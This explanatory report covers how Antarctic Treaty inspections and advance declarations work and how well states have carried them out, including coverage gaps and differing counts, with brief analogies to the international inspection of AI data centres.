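# Antarctic Treaty inspections as a check on peaceful use, and what they suggest for AI facilities

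## The ban on military activity in Antarctica and why it came with inspections

The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and lets the states that take decisions under it inspect each other's stations there. Twelve states signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. It bans military measures, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste everywhere south of 60 degrees south latitude, including on ice shelves, and it sets territorial claims aside. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a commentary by a former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020, describes the treaty as the first arms control treaty of the Cold War. Its negotiators had to persuade rival powers to admit each other's officials, and the negotiators of any agreement under which states checked each other's AI data centres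 would have to do the same.

### Claims and stations in the late 1950s

Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Australia's claim was the largest, at about 42 per cent of the continent according to a background chapter by the Australian Parliament. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but each maintained that it had grounds to make one. No state claimed Marie Byrd Land, a large wedge of the continent.

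Three of the claims overlapped on and around the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. The British claim included the whole Argentine sector and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one (Hayton, 1960, *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*). Formal claims overlapped nowhere else. The British called the peninsula Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martin Land.

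Countries built stations on land that other countries claimed. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported in 1959 that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land claimed by Australia. The US Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, on land claimed by New Zealand. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records that Admiral Burke worried at the January meeting that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot".

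Most of these expeditions had gone south for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of coordinated research on the Earth. A committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions ran the programme, which kept it at some distance from governments. The Soviet Union took a leading part in the Antarctic planning from 1955. Under a gentleman's agreement that nobody would use the work for political gain, scientists from rival states worked on the same continent without quarrelling over territorial claims.

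But the agreement ended with the programme. Hayton pointed out that from 1 January 1959, whatever a state did in Antarctica would again count in full towards a claim, until a treaty came into force. Military worries added to the pressure. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* (1958) set out to assess what the planned growth of Soviet activity meant for the United States, and the next year an article in the magazine *Missiles and Rockets* reported fears that Soviet bases could support missile-armed submarines.

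*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957) passed on State Department studies of two of the several options Washington had considered for Antarctica, a condominium (joint rule by several states) and a United Nations trusteeship. The harder question was what to do about the Soviet Union. In January 1958 the diplomats asked the military chiefs whether it could "be better controlled in or out" of an international regime. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, had at first wanted the United States to claim wide areas at once. He changed his mind because he saw no way to push the Soviet Union out without force and because other governments would not support the attempt, according to a declassified record of a 1958 National Security Council discussion published by the advocacy group ICAAD. On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the eleven other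 countries with Antarctic research programmes to a conference: the seven claimants, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

### What the treaty bans, permits and sets aside

Article IV deals with territorial claims, and the rest of the treaty depends on it. A state that signs does not give up its own claim or accept anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica strengthens or weakens its claim. Diplomats call this "freezing" the legal position. The text was hard to agree on. In the first days of the conference, in October 1959, the French delegation proposed dropping the paragraph under which signing implied no recognition of other states' claims. *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (Phleger, 1959) reports that the Americans told the French they considered the paragraph essential.

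If Australia's title to its sector had been settled, a Soviet or American inspector there would have been a foreign official on Australian soil, and Australia could have insisted that inspectors get its permission. Article IV froze territorial claims, so no state has to accept that anyone holds that power.

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases and fortifications, military manoeuvres, and the testing of any type of weapon. Because the words "inter alia" (among other things) precede the ban on military measures and "such as" precedes the examples, CSIS reads the article broadly, treating military measures as one kind of non-peaceful use and the three examples as an incomplete list of military measures. The treaty does not define "peaceful", so the status of an activity outside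 the examples depends on how a state interprets the word.

A second paragraph of Article I permits the use of military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. Several signatories relied on their armed forces for transport and supply and could not have stayed in Antarctica without this provision. Paul Daniels, the American diplomat who ran the preparatory talks, explained this to the Soviet ambassador over lunch, according to his own account in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). The American draft had referred only to peaceful scientific purposes. Daniels suggested dropping the limit to science, partly so that military personnel could serve as inspectors, and the ambassador showed no sign of disagreement.

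Because of this permission, a naval officer at a station or an air force transport on its runway does not by itself break the treaty. An inspector has to work out what the officer and the aircraft are there to do, which is much harder to see than a gun emplacement. The later arguments about dual-use equipment arise from this difficulty.

Article V prohibits nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there, but it allows states to power a station or a ship with a reactor. The article came late and against the wishes of the United States, which wanted to keep the option of "peaceful nuclear explosions" for scientific purposes. *Cold Calculations*, a paper in *Diplomatic History*, argues that no nation opposed an atom-free Antarctica more. Southern hemisphere governments feared what such explosions would do to their populations and pressed until Washington conceded.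 The paper adds that Soviet behaviour on the question was so changeable that it threatened to derail the treaty. A flat ban is also easier to inspect, because it is far easier to establish that no explosion has taken place than that an explosion was peaceful.

The claimant states had their own reasons to want Articles I and V. CSIS notes that they had agreed not to enforce their claims and did not want anyone to threaten their homelands from territory they claimed but could not administer.

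### The states and bodies that run the treaty

When the Australian Parliament's chapter was written, the treaty had 58 parties. Of these, 29 were Consultative Parties, made up of the twelve original signatories and seventeen others that had qualified by carrying out substantial research in Antarctica. Only the Consultative Parties may make decisions and send inspectors. They decide by consensus at the Consultative Meeting, which they take turns hosting and which the other parties attend without a vote. The 48th meeting, in Hiroshima, adopted its measures on 21 May 2026, according to *Measures ATCM 48 2026 in pursuance of the Antarctic Treaty* (2026) in the Dutch government's treaty database. A small secretariat in Buenos Aires has supported the meetings since 2004. The other agreement relevant to inspections is the Environmental Protocol, which the parties signed in Madrid in 1991 and which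 entered into force in 1998. It designates Antarctica as a natural reserve, bans mining, and requires states to assess the environmental impact of their planned activities. It also set up a Committee for Environmental Protection to advise the Consultative Meeting, and it has its own inspection article.

### How inspection got into the treaty

In the 1950s the Soviet Union was an unlikely partner for an inspection agreement. At the Geneva summit of 1955, it did not approve President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal, which would have let the two powers photograph each other's territory from the air. At the London disarmament talks of 1957, the Americans offered to limit the plan to a zone in the Arctic, and Moscow dismissed that too. In January 1959 the United States invited the other eleven countries to exchange observers with its Antarctic expedition, and most accepted. According to *United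 States Proposal*, a New Zealand press report of the time in Papers Past, the Soviet Union first indicated tentative approval and then declined for no known reason.

By October 1959, the United States had made inspection a formal condition of joining the treaty. The National Security Council had touched on how difficult inspection would be under an Antarctic regime in a 1958 discussion. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the delegation to the conference, lists "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica" second among the terms the treaty had to contain, directly after peaceful use. The paper also lists the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as states without which the treaty should not take effect. The Americans therefore needed the Soviet Union, the government most opposed to inspection, to accept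 it.

They obtained it before the conference opened, in informal meetings that the twelve governments held in Washington. At the 26th meeting, on 11 November 1958, the American delegation tabled draft articles, one of which provided for observers to ensure peaceful use. There was talk at that stage of limiting how many observers a state could have, but on 28 April 1959 Daniels and a Soviet embassy official, Yuri Filippov, agreed that both sides might accept a text with no limit. At the lunch on 11 May the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, said he did not foresee "any major difficulties" over the inspection article. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that only two questions still divided the two powers: which other states could join the treaty, and how to settle disputes under it. In September inspection became item 4 on the conference agenda, listed as a subject "studied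 by the Working Group" (Australian embassy cable, National Archives of Australia, 1959).

Daniels recorded no explanation for why Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica but refused them elsewhere. The most likely reason is that it gave up little by accepting them. No inspector would set foot on Soviet territory, the stations held scientists and supplies, and Soviet officials could inspect McMurdo in return. The Soviet Union also had much to gain, since the treaty secured its place on a continent where most of its bases stood on land claimed by other countries. If this is right, the episode is only weak evidence that a state will open facilities it considers vital.

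The United States did less well on settling disputes. It had hoped the International Court of Justice would have compulsory jurisdiction where consultation failed, though the position paper did not make this an absolute condition. Hayton described the American and British efforts as completely unsuccessful, because the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries would not accept obligatory adjudication. The treaty therefore gave states a strong right to inspect, but no court could rule on what they saw unless the parties to the dispute agreed to go to it.

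Washington also insisted on a right to inspect alone. CSIS traces this to the Korean War, when the Americans ran into difficulties trying to carry out inspections with several other countries. A mixed team can go only where its members agree to go and report only what they agree to report, so any member can block it, whereas a national team needs nobody's consent. The treaty accordingly has no neutral inspectorate, and it allows joint inspections without requiring them. The drawback is that every report comes from a government with a stake in the result, and a state that doubts a rival's report has to send its own people.

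The American negotiators wanted inspections for reasons beyond Antarctica. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the inspection provisions would protect the parties against violations and teach them in detail how international inspection works in practice. The United States hoped this experience would help it reach agreements with Moscow on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament, on which the Soviet Union was then unwilling to accept terms. According to CSIS, the wish to show that inspection need not be hostile also influenced how the Americans behaved when they began inspecting in the 1960s.

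Papers Past's *Full Agreement on Antarctic*, a report of the signing, described the arrangement as the world's first international inspection system. Whether it did what Phleger hoped is harder to establish. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, credit it with paving the way for the inspection regimes of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both men know the system from the inside, Press as a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division. But the fact that these regimes came later doesn't show that the Antarctic one helped bring them about. The 1987 treaty, the first of the three to put American inspectors at missile sites inside the Soviet Union, came 28 years after the Antarctic Treaty was signed, and Soviet policy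 had changed a great deal in the meantime.

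## What Article VII allows inspectors to do and obliges states to declare

Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) has five short paragraphs. The first four give the Consultative Parties the right to inspect other states' activities in Antarctica. The fifth obliges every party, whether or not it has that right, to give advance notice of its expeditions, stations, and military personnel and equipment. Hosts have generally let inspectors in, but many states have neglected to give the required notice.

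### Who may inspect

Only a Consultative Party may appoint observers, and under paragraph 1 they must be its own nationals. It must tell every other Consultative Party their names and when their appointments end. The text doesn't require it to say which stations the observers will visit, when they will arrive or what they are looking for, and the host has no way under the text to object to a name. There is no limit on the number of observers, because the negotiators dropped that idea in 1959.

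The nationality rule leaves the right to inspect with governments. A state cannot appoint a scientist from a neutral country, and a state without consultative status cannot take part by lending its nationals to a friendly state that has it. In a joint inspection, each government names its own nationals. The rule applies only to observers, and Article VIII sets no nationality condition for the staff who accompany them, such as interpreters.

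The twelve original signatories hold consultative status permanently, but under Article IX the seventeen that qualified later keep it only while they do substantial research in Antarctica. According to Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, an applicant must also have joined the Environmental Protocol and be accepted by consensus of the existing Consultative Parties. Ferrada, a Chilean professor of international law, calls the consensus condition political and treats it as a veto in practice for each of the 29. The treaty has 58 parties, so half of the states that have promised to keep Antarctica peaceful have no right to inspect the others.

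That number did not change in 2026. Canada, Belarus and Turkey applied for consultative status at the Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima in May, but the meeting failed to approve them, Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Russia doubted that Canada did enough research, given that it has no Antarctic infrastructure of its own and no fully developed national programme. Other governments were concerned that Belarusian research was not visible enough and that Belarus worked little with anyone but Russia. The war in Ukraine, which is itself a Consultative Party, lay behind these disputes. Ferrada says the Canadian and Belarusian applications became linked, so that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

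The applicants mainly wanted consultative status so they could take part in decisions. But the treaty reserves the right to inspect for consultative parties, so disputes over that status also determine who may inspect. Canada must send its declarations to the other parties but cannot send inspectors to check theirs.

States outside the treaty are a separate gap, because they owe no declarations and have no treaty duty to open their stations. Article X commits the parties only to "exert appropriate efforts" to stop anyone from acting against the treaty's principles. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) records that the Secretariat's head told the meeting that a state outside the treaty had approached him about the possibility of working in Antarctica. The meeting asked the Secretariat to inform the parties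 immediately if any such state announced plans to work there.

### What is open to inspection

Paragraph 2 gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". Paragraph 3 requires hosts to keep all areas, including the stations, installations and equipment in them, open to inspection at all times. The text contains no exceptions, so a host cannot close a laboratory because its work is confidential or delay inspectors until the end of the season.

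Territorial claims do not limit the right to inspect. American inspectors visited three stations in the Ross Sea region in 2020 without informing New Zealand, which claims the area. CSIS presents these visits as evidence that a territorial claim cannot prevent an unannounced inspection. The same team inspected a specially protected area, which no one may enter without a permit, to show that protected areas are not exempt. Argentina argued in 2017 that such inspections bring more people into places the parties may have protected to keep people out, and that inspectors would do better to visit sites where activities might cause damage.

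Argentina made the point in the *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States, 2017), which surveyed nine governments and ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups. The respondents disagreed about private facilities. France, Germany, Norway, South Africa, the United Kingdom and ASOC wanted inspections to include tourist facilities. Australia thought inspections were primarily for checking what the parties themselves do, and that other tools were available for private operators. Article VII does not distinguish between government and private sites, so inspectors have the right to look at tourist camps, and the dispute is about how to spend limited inspection time.

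The treaty does not define "inspection". Article VII gives access to places and equipment, but it does not mention reading records, questioning staff, taking samples or examining what is on a computer. A host could show inspectors a satellite receiver, decline to say who gets the data, and plausibly argue that it had done everything paragraph 3 requires. Inspectors do ask such questions, and staff usually answer, but out of courtesy and habit.

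Ships and aircraft are open to inspection only "at points of discharging or embarking cargoes or personnel in Antarctica". Inspectors may therefore inspect a supply ship while it unloads at a station, but not when it is fifty miles offshore. CSIS summarises the right as covering any ship or aircraft, which is broader than the text. The restriction is consistent with Article VI, which preserves the rights of states on the high seas, where a ship generally answers only to the state whose flag it flies. The treaty area extends to 60 degrees south, so it includes a wide belt of ocean where inspectors have no right to board anything. Several governments in the 2017 survey wanted more inspections of vessels, but Article VII would still allow these only where the vessels load or unload cargo or personnel.

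Paragraph 4 partly makes up for this. Any Consultative Party may carry out aerial observation over any area of Antarctica at any time, without naming observers or giving notice. The Soviet Union, which had not accepted "open skies" at home, thus allowed it over its Antarctic stations. An observer in the air can count buildings, antennas and vehicles, or find a ship that no inspector may board, but cannot tell what the buildings contain or what the antennas are for.

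A state can use any of these rights without further agreement. Article IX lets the Consultative Meeting adopt measures to facilitate inspections, and those measures need the approval of every Consultative Party. But the article's last paragraph lets states exercise their treaty rights whether or not the meeting has adopted such measures. Without that provision, a government that disliked inspections could have held them up for years by refusing to agree on the procedure.

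### Which state's law applies to an inspector

Article IV left open whose territory the stations stand on, and therefore whose courts could try a person for something done there. Article VIII settles the question for inspectors by making them subject only to the jurisdiction of their own state for anything they do in Antarctica as part of the job. The rule also covers accompanying staff, and scientists whom the parties exchange between their stations.

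This means a host cannot lawfully arrest a foreign inspector for trespass or spying, even at a station on land that the host claims as its own. Without such a rule, an inspector in the sector that Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom all claim might have faced three sets of criminal law. Jurisdiction over other people in Antarctica is less certain. Article VIII leaves each state's position on it unchanged and requires states that disagree about a case to consult immediately. The protection also applies only in Antarctica, so it does not cover an inspector changing planes in Punta Arenas or Christchurch.

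Observers can only enter a station, look around and write a report, which Article IX requires the inspecting state to pass to the other Consultative Parties. They have no authority over the people there and cannot seize equipment, order an activity to stop or demand changes.

### What the Environmental Protocol adds

Article 14 of the Environmental Protocol provides for inspections to protect the Antarctic environment. Observers carry out these inspections under Article VII of the treaty and have access to the same places. In practice, one visit usually serves both purposes.

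Article 14 of the Protocol, which covers environmental inspections, is stricter than Article VII in some respects. Article VII lets the Consultative Parties inspect, whereas Article 14 requires them to arrange inspections, alone or together, though it sets no number. Hosts must cooperate fully with the observers and open the records that the Protocol makes them keep. An inspector who doubts that a station is handling its waste properly can therefore ask to see those records, but one who doubts that a radar is there for research has no equivalent provision to rely on.

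Article 14 also requires an inspection report to go first to the inspected state, which may comment. The report and any comments then go to all the parties and to the Committee for Environmental Protection. The next Consultative Meeting considers them, after which they become public.

The article also allows the Consultative Meeting to appoint observers, under procedures that the meeting would first have to establish. It has never used this option. These observers would not have to be nationals of the state that sent them, and they would report on behalf of all the parties. That would answer the complaint that every inspection report comes from a government with a stake in the result. Unlike national inspections, however, these would require consensus. All 29 Consultative Parties, including the state whose station the others most wanted to see, would have to accept the procedures and then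 the observers.

The Protocol also has fewer members than the treaty, with 42 states in June 2023 compared with the treaty's 56.

### What states must declare in advance

Paragraph 5 applies to all the parties. Each must inform the others when the treaty takes effect for it, and afterwards give advance notice of:

- all expeditions to and within Antarctica by its ships or nationals, and all expeditions that it hosts the organisation of or that set out from its territory;
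- all stations in Antarctica that its nationals occupy;
- any military personnel or equipment that it intends to bring in for the purposes Article I allows.

The first item requires Chile to announce a foreign expedition that sails from Punta Arenas, and Australia to announce one that leaves from Hobart. It therefore covers some activity by states outside the treaty, and it also applies to private expeditions, including cruises.

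The third item, notice of military personnel, lets inspectors find a violation without establishing what the personnel are for. Suppose a state flies ten soldiers to its station to drive tractors. Article I permits this, and an inspector alleging a breach of that article would have to show that the soldiers were there for a different, prohibited purpose. But if the state sent them without giving notice, it has broken Article VII regardless of what they did. An inspector only has to compare the list of declared personnel with the people at the station.

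Paragraph 5(c) requires advance declaration only of what counts as military, a term the treaty does not define. A satellite receiver that belongs to a civilian space agency is not obviously military equipment, even if the armed forces use its data, and its owner can reasonably say that the paragraph doesn't apply. So the advance declaration is weakest for dual-use equipment, where inspectors most need the help.

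### How the electronic exchange system works

For many years states sent their declarations to each other as diplomatic notes. In 2012 the Consultative Meeting decided that states would instead use a website, the Electronic Information Exchange System, which the Secretariat maintains. The parties have also agreed on a list of what to enter, which goes well beyond what Article VII requires. The version of the list in force after the 2023 meeting has three parts.

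| Part | When states file it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-season information | Preferably by 1 October, and no later than the start of the activity | Stations, ships, aircraft, research rockets, military personnel and equipment, private expeditions, planned visits to protected areas |
| Annual report | After the southern summer, before 1 October | Research in the past year, updates to the pre-season entries, permits, environmental monitoring |
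| Permanent information | At any time | Stations and refuges, automatic recording stations, ships, aircraft, military items, national laws, cooperation agreements |

In the military entries, states are supposed to give the number of officers and enlisted personnel in their expeditions and the number and types of any armaments. For other military equipment, they give the site, coordinates, type and purpose. For each naval ship, they give the name, number of voyages, departure dates, ports, areas of operation and purpose of the trip, and they provide similar details for military aircraft. Research rockets have a separate heading, whoever launches them, which covers the launch site, direction, maximum altitude and the area where the rocket will come down.

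The list has no heading for civilian satellite ground stations or civilian radars. Such equipment would appear, if at all, under research projects or under automatic recording stations, where the entry covers what the station measures and how often. No item in the list covers who else receives the data.

### How well states keep it up

The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty reviewed ten years of reporting for the 2023 meeting and found that many sections were little used, or less used than before. According to the Secretariat, the share of annual reports that states submitted had fallen from 94 per cent to 72 per cent. Only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the past ten years, according to CSIS. The reports that states did submit usually omitted some topics, including some that the treaty itself requires. Hardly any party had filled in the entries on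 military personnel and equipment.

These percentages count annual reports, which states file after the season ends. Article VII requires advance notice, and a state could file its annual report promptly every year without ever giving that notice. The percentages therefore don't measure how well states comply with paragraph 5. The empty military entries are better evidence, and they point to widespread failure to comply.

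States do not always leave those entries blank because they have nothing to enter. In 2020, American inspectors found military personnel at both the Italian and the South Korean stations they visited. A reader cannot tell whether a blank entry means that there are no soldiers or that nobody filled in the form.

China is the most prominent case. CSIS reports that China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022 and then submitted reports for two recent seasons, and argues that the gap casts doubt on Chinese motives and capabilities. During those years China was starting work on a new station on Inexpressible Island in the Ross Sea, which its neighbours could reasonably want to know about. But 19 of the 29 Consultative Parties missed at least one year in ten. Because most states fail to file at some point, a missing report is weak evidence that a particular state is hiding something. A gap of several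 years would be a serious warning sign if nearly every state filed.

The Secretariat suggested some ordinary reasons for the decline: the data may be difficult to collect, the questions may be hard to understand, governments may see little use in the answers, and national programmes may struggle to find and train someone to enter them. These reasons are plausible for monitoring data or lists of research projects, but less convincing for the military entries, since a government knows how many officers it has sent to Antarctica. Reluctance or indifference seems a more likely explanation for those entries than confusion.

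The parties have mostly responded by trying to make the system easier to use. In 2023 some said they were disappointed by the incomplete entries, and all agreed that simplification was important. The meeting made three small changes to the list and asked the Secretariat whether states could upload their information from a spreadsheet. The Secretariat had suggested going further and fully revising the amount and type of information the parties ask for.

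The subject has received more attention since then. Shibata's slides on the 2025 Milan meeting, *What has happened at Milan ATCM?* (2025), call transparency "the key for Antarctic governance" and list the exchange system as one means of achieving it. In May 2026 the Hiroshima meeting adopted a resolution recommending that the Consultative Parties "redouble efforts" to use the system, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). The communiqué does not give a new filing rate. The resolution only recommends that governments do what the treaty has required of them since 1961, and the treaty provides no penalty for a state that does not file.

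### Why an inspection needs a declaration

Inspectors see what is at one place on one day, and to judge whether any of it is a problem, they need to know what should be there. Suppose a state has declared ten naval personnel and two transport aircraft at a station, and inspectors find forty personnel and undeclared equipment. They can report the discrepancy without deciding whether the forty are doing anything wrong, and the state has to explain it. If the state had declared nothing, the inspectors would only have found forty people in a place where Article I allows them to be. Inspectors counting AI chips in a data centre would likewise need a declared total to compare with their count.

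Declarations also help inspectors decide where to go. Antarctica is larger than Europe, and travel there is slow and expensive. In the 2017 survey, governments said their preparation included reading the exchange system and other databases and picking out points worth checking on the ground. Declarations are particularly important for ships, because inspectors may board only where a ship is loading or unloading and so need some idea of where it will be and when. For a government's own ships, the pre-season entries cover planned departure dates, ports and areas of operation, but not the day of unloading, which inspectors have to estimate. If a state files nothing, inspectors lack even these details, and its ships are hard to inspect at the places where the treaty allows it.

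A written declaration also commits the state that makes it. A government can blame a blank entry on a confusing form, but if it enters a false figure, it has misled 57 other governments and can expect them to object.

The American team prepared for its 2020 inspections using the exchange system and other public information. One of the sites it chose was the new station on Inexpressible Island, for which China had filed no annual reports since 2017. Inspectors at the Italian or Korean station could at least look for a filing to compare with what they saw. The team saw everything it asked to see. It also noted that states used the system very differently, and encouraged them to maintain or increase the information they shared.

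In the 2017 survey, Norway warned against filling in too much of the checklist from documents before a visit, because what inspectors find on the spot is the most interesting part. That is a fair point about the visit itself, since a team that arrives with all its answers written down may stop looking. Inspectors would also need no baseline to recognize some violations, such as a missile battery, which would break the treaty whether or not anyone had declared it.

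Declarations help inspectors much less when equipment has both civilian and military uses. Suppose a state declared a satellite receiver's coordinates, type and purpose. An inspector could visit the site and confirm the location and type. But a receiver declared as collecting weather data would look the same if it were also passing signals to a navy.

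## How often states have inspected, and which stations they missed

States began inspecting under Article VII in 1963, two years after the treaty took effect. New Zealand went first and inspected the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole, according to CSIS. The two governments were on good terms, and McMurdo stands on land that New Zealand claims, so they could try out the procedure with little risk of a quarrel.

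The American inspection of 1964 was a harder test because the team went to two Soviet stations. *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas* (Conde Garrido, 2023) records that the team also visited two Argentine stations that season, Decepción and Esperanza. Conde Garrido, an Argentine diplomat, took his figures from the treaty secretariat's inspection database.

American officials planned the visits so that surprise inspections "should not disrupt the very harmony and international cooperation" that the treaty was meant to preserve. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the team to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been "both friendly and cooperative with the United States" there, and that Washington wanted this to continue. The inspectors' published report went to Congress in September 1964 as eight pages of a longer document on Antarctic policy, according to the notes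 to *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966).

At that time only the twelve original signatories could inspect. Three other states, Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Poland, had joined the treaty, but none yet did enough research to qualify. Poland later became a Consultative Party but has still never carried out an inspection.

The Soviet Union was slow to reciprocate the American inspection. CSIS attributes this to Moscow's general opposition to inspections, which outweighed its interest in watching its rivals. Conde Garrido's list of inspections of Argentine stations includes a Soviet one at Marambio in 1988–89, about 25 years after the Americans first inspected Soviet stations.

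### Sixty inspections by 2020

The database listed 60 inspections up to February 2020, when the last pre-pandemic inspections ended. Conde Garrido counts 335 station visits during them, leaving out ships, refuges, historic sites and protected areas. The average inspection covered five or six stations.

The pace of inspections increased in the 1980s and then held roughly steady. CSIS counts 13 inspections before 1985, eight of them American, or a little more than one every two years. Conde Garrido counts 34 by 2000, leaving 21 from 1985 onward, about 1.4 a year. He counts another 26 over the next two decades, or 1.3 a year. States did not inspect more often after the Environmental Protocol made inspections a duty in 1998.

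Twelve states inspected in the first three decades of the treaty and 22 in the next three, according to CSIS. Of the 29 Consultative Parties, 23 have inspected at least once. Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay never have, although Uruguay sent an observer with an Argentine and Chilean team in 2018–19. NTI's reference page *Antarctic Treaty* lists the same 23 countries for the period up to 2015, so the group had stopped growing by then.

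Joint inspections account for much of the growth. In 1988–89, France and Germany carried out one, and the United Kingdom and New Zealand carried out another. Conde Garrido counts five joint inspections among the 34 up to 2000, and 11 among the 26 since. Joint inspections cover an average of eight stations each, compared with fewer than five when a state inspects alone.

The 2017 survey by the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea and the United States listed every country that had inspected since 1998, 20 in all. Twelve of them had taken part only once, and nine of those 12 had done so as part of a joint team.

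The United States has visited 100 stations, the United Kingdom 93 and Australia 46. Conde Garrido puts their combined share at just over 70 per cent of the total, but he appears to credit a joint visit to every country on the team, so their true share is probably a little lower. The United States carried out all seven of the inspections that reached Argentine stations before 1986.

Russia and China have inspected very little. Russia joined the United States for two inspections, in January and December 2012, when relations between the two governments were better. China inspected in 1990 and 2015. It opened three stations between 2009 and 2024 and now has five, so other states inspect China far more often than it inspects them. Russian and Chinese officials can read the reports that other states publish, but inspection is still less mutual in practice than the treaty allows. A government that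 seldom inspects also has less reason to defend the practice if others want to limit it.

### Why published counts differ

A 2024 CSIS commentary by Muntean gave the number of US inspections as 17, while the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (May 2024) gave it as 15. Muntean's later article, *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026), described an inspection in January 2026 as the 16th, which fits the White House figure.

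None of these sources explains the difference, but they most likely define an inspection differently. A database could list the two 2012 inspections with Russia separately, or they could be counted as two parts of one programme. An official American count might also leave out an inspection that several countries shared. Counting the two 2012 inspections as one would halve the difference.

Australia's figures have a similar problem. The Australian Antarctic Division, the government agency that runs Australia's stations, called its inspection of early 2020 the tenth since 1963. Its page on inspections now gives a total of 12, but lists only one later inspection, in December 2023. The discrepancy may come from 2005. Three Australians inspected stations on Ross Island that January, and Australia took part in a separate inspection with the United Kingdom and Peru in February, according to the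 Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*. The total by 2020 is ten if these count as one inspection programme and eleven if they count as two, which would make the 2023 inspection the twelfth.

Sources also differ on how many places each country has inspected. CSIS counts 138 sites in eight inspections for the United Kingdom, by far the most of any country, but Conde Garrido counts 93 stations, fewer than for the United States. CSIS's figure probably includes ships, historic sites and protected areas, which Conde Garrido leaves out. The 2017 survey dates the last inspection of the French station Dumont d'Urville to 1994 and the Australian agency dates it to 1995, because the Antarctic summer runs across the New Year.

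These differences do not change the trends, but they make small comparisons between countries unreliable. Counting station visits measures coverage better than counting inspections, since one inspection may cover a single station or more than a dozen.

### Which stations inspectors visit

Inspectors go mostly where travel is easiest. The six most visited stations are all in the South Shetland Islands, just north of the Antarctic Peninsula. Russia's Bellingshausen received 15 visits; Uruguay's Artigas, China's Great Wall and South Korea's King Sejong 12 each; Poland's Arctowski 11; and Brazil's Comandante Ferraz 10. Together they received 72 of the 335 station visits, more than a fifth.

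Inspections have also been uneven within Argentina's network. Argentina has received more inspections than any other state, but three-quarters of the visits went to five of its 13 stations. Three others, Matienzo, Melchior and Primavera, had received none when Conde Garrido wrote in 2023.

CSIS found that the seven claimant states generally inspect inside the areas they claim. The United Kingdom went outside its claim in only two of its eight inspections, and Argentina and Chile never have. CSIS suggests that claimants usually inspect within their claims because they know the region, have ships and aircraft there, and want to know what other countries are doing in "their" area. Australia is the main exception and has sent teams to the Ross Sea and the Peninsula.

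A station's chance of being inspected therefore depends more on which country claims the territory and how many ships pass by than on how much anyone suspects it. The United States claims no Antarctic territory and can travel widely, so a drop in American inspections reduces coverage more than one would expect from the number of inspections alone.

The 2017 survey also listed 40 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998, including 34 that had never been inspected. Not all 40 matter equally, since 16 were camps and two were refuges. The United States said any such list should show which stations were still in use. Australia argued that inspectors should spend their limited time on major facilities, which pose a greater environmental risk. France said that the lack of an earlier inspection could not be the only reason to choose a site.

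But five of the 40 were open all year: Belgrano II and Orcadas (Argentina), Dumont d'Urville (France), and Mirny and Progress (Russia). People live there through the winter, when no inspector comes, and the stations are large enough to hold equipment that other states might want to see. The table below combines the survey's list with Conde Garrido's data and the Australian records.

| Station | Operator | Record of inspections on the ground |
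|---|---|---|
| Belgrano II | Argentina | One visit by 2023, in 1982–83 |
| Molodezhnaya | Russia | None between 1983 and 2020 |
| Dumont d'Urville | France | None between 1994–95 and December 2023 |
| Mirny | Russia | None between 1994 and 2017 |
| Orcadas | Argentina | None between 1994–95 and 2017 |
| Progress | Russia | None by 2017 |

In 2012, a joint American and Russian team inspected India's Bharati station and China's Zhongshan station, both near Russia's Progress station in the Larsemann Hills in East Antarctica. A joint team can share costs and build trust, but this one did not inspect Progress, which was still on the list of uninspected facilities five years later.

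Even McMurdo, the largest station on the continent, went without inspection from 1991, when the parties adopted the Environmental Protocol, until Australian inspectors arrived in January 2005. It can hold up to 1,200 people and was one of the first two stations anyone inspected.

Australia has inspected several stations that earlier inspections missed. In 2010 its observers made the first inspection of the Russian station Soyuz. In 2020 they made the first inspections of South Korea's Jang Bogo, the Chinese sites at Taishan and on Inexpressible Island, and the Belarusian station Mountain Evening.

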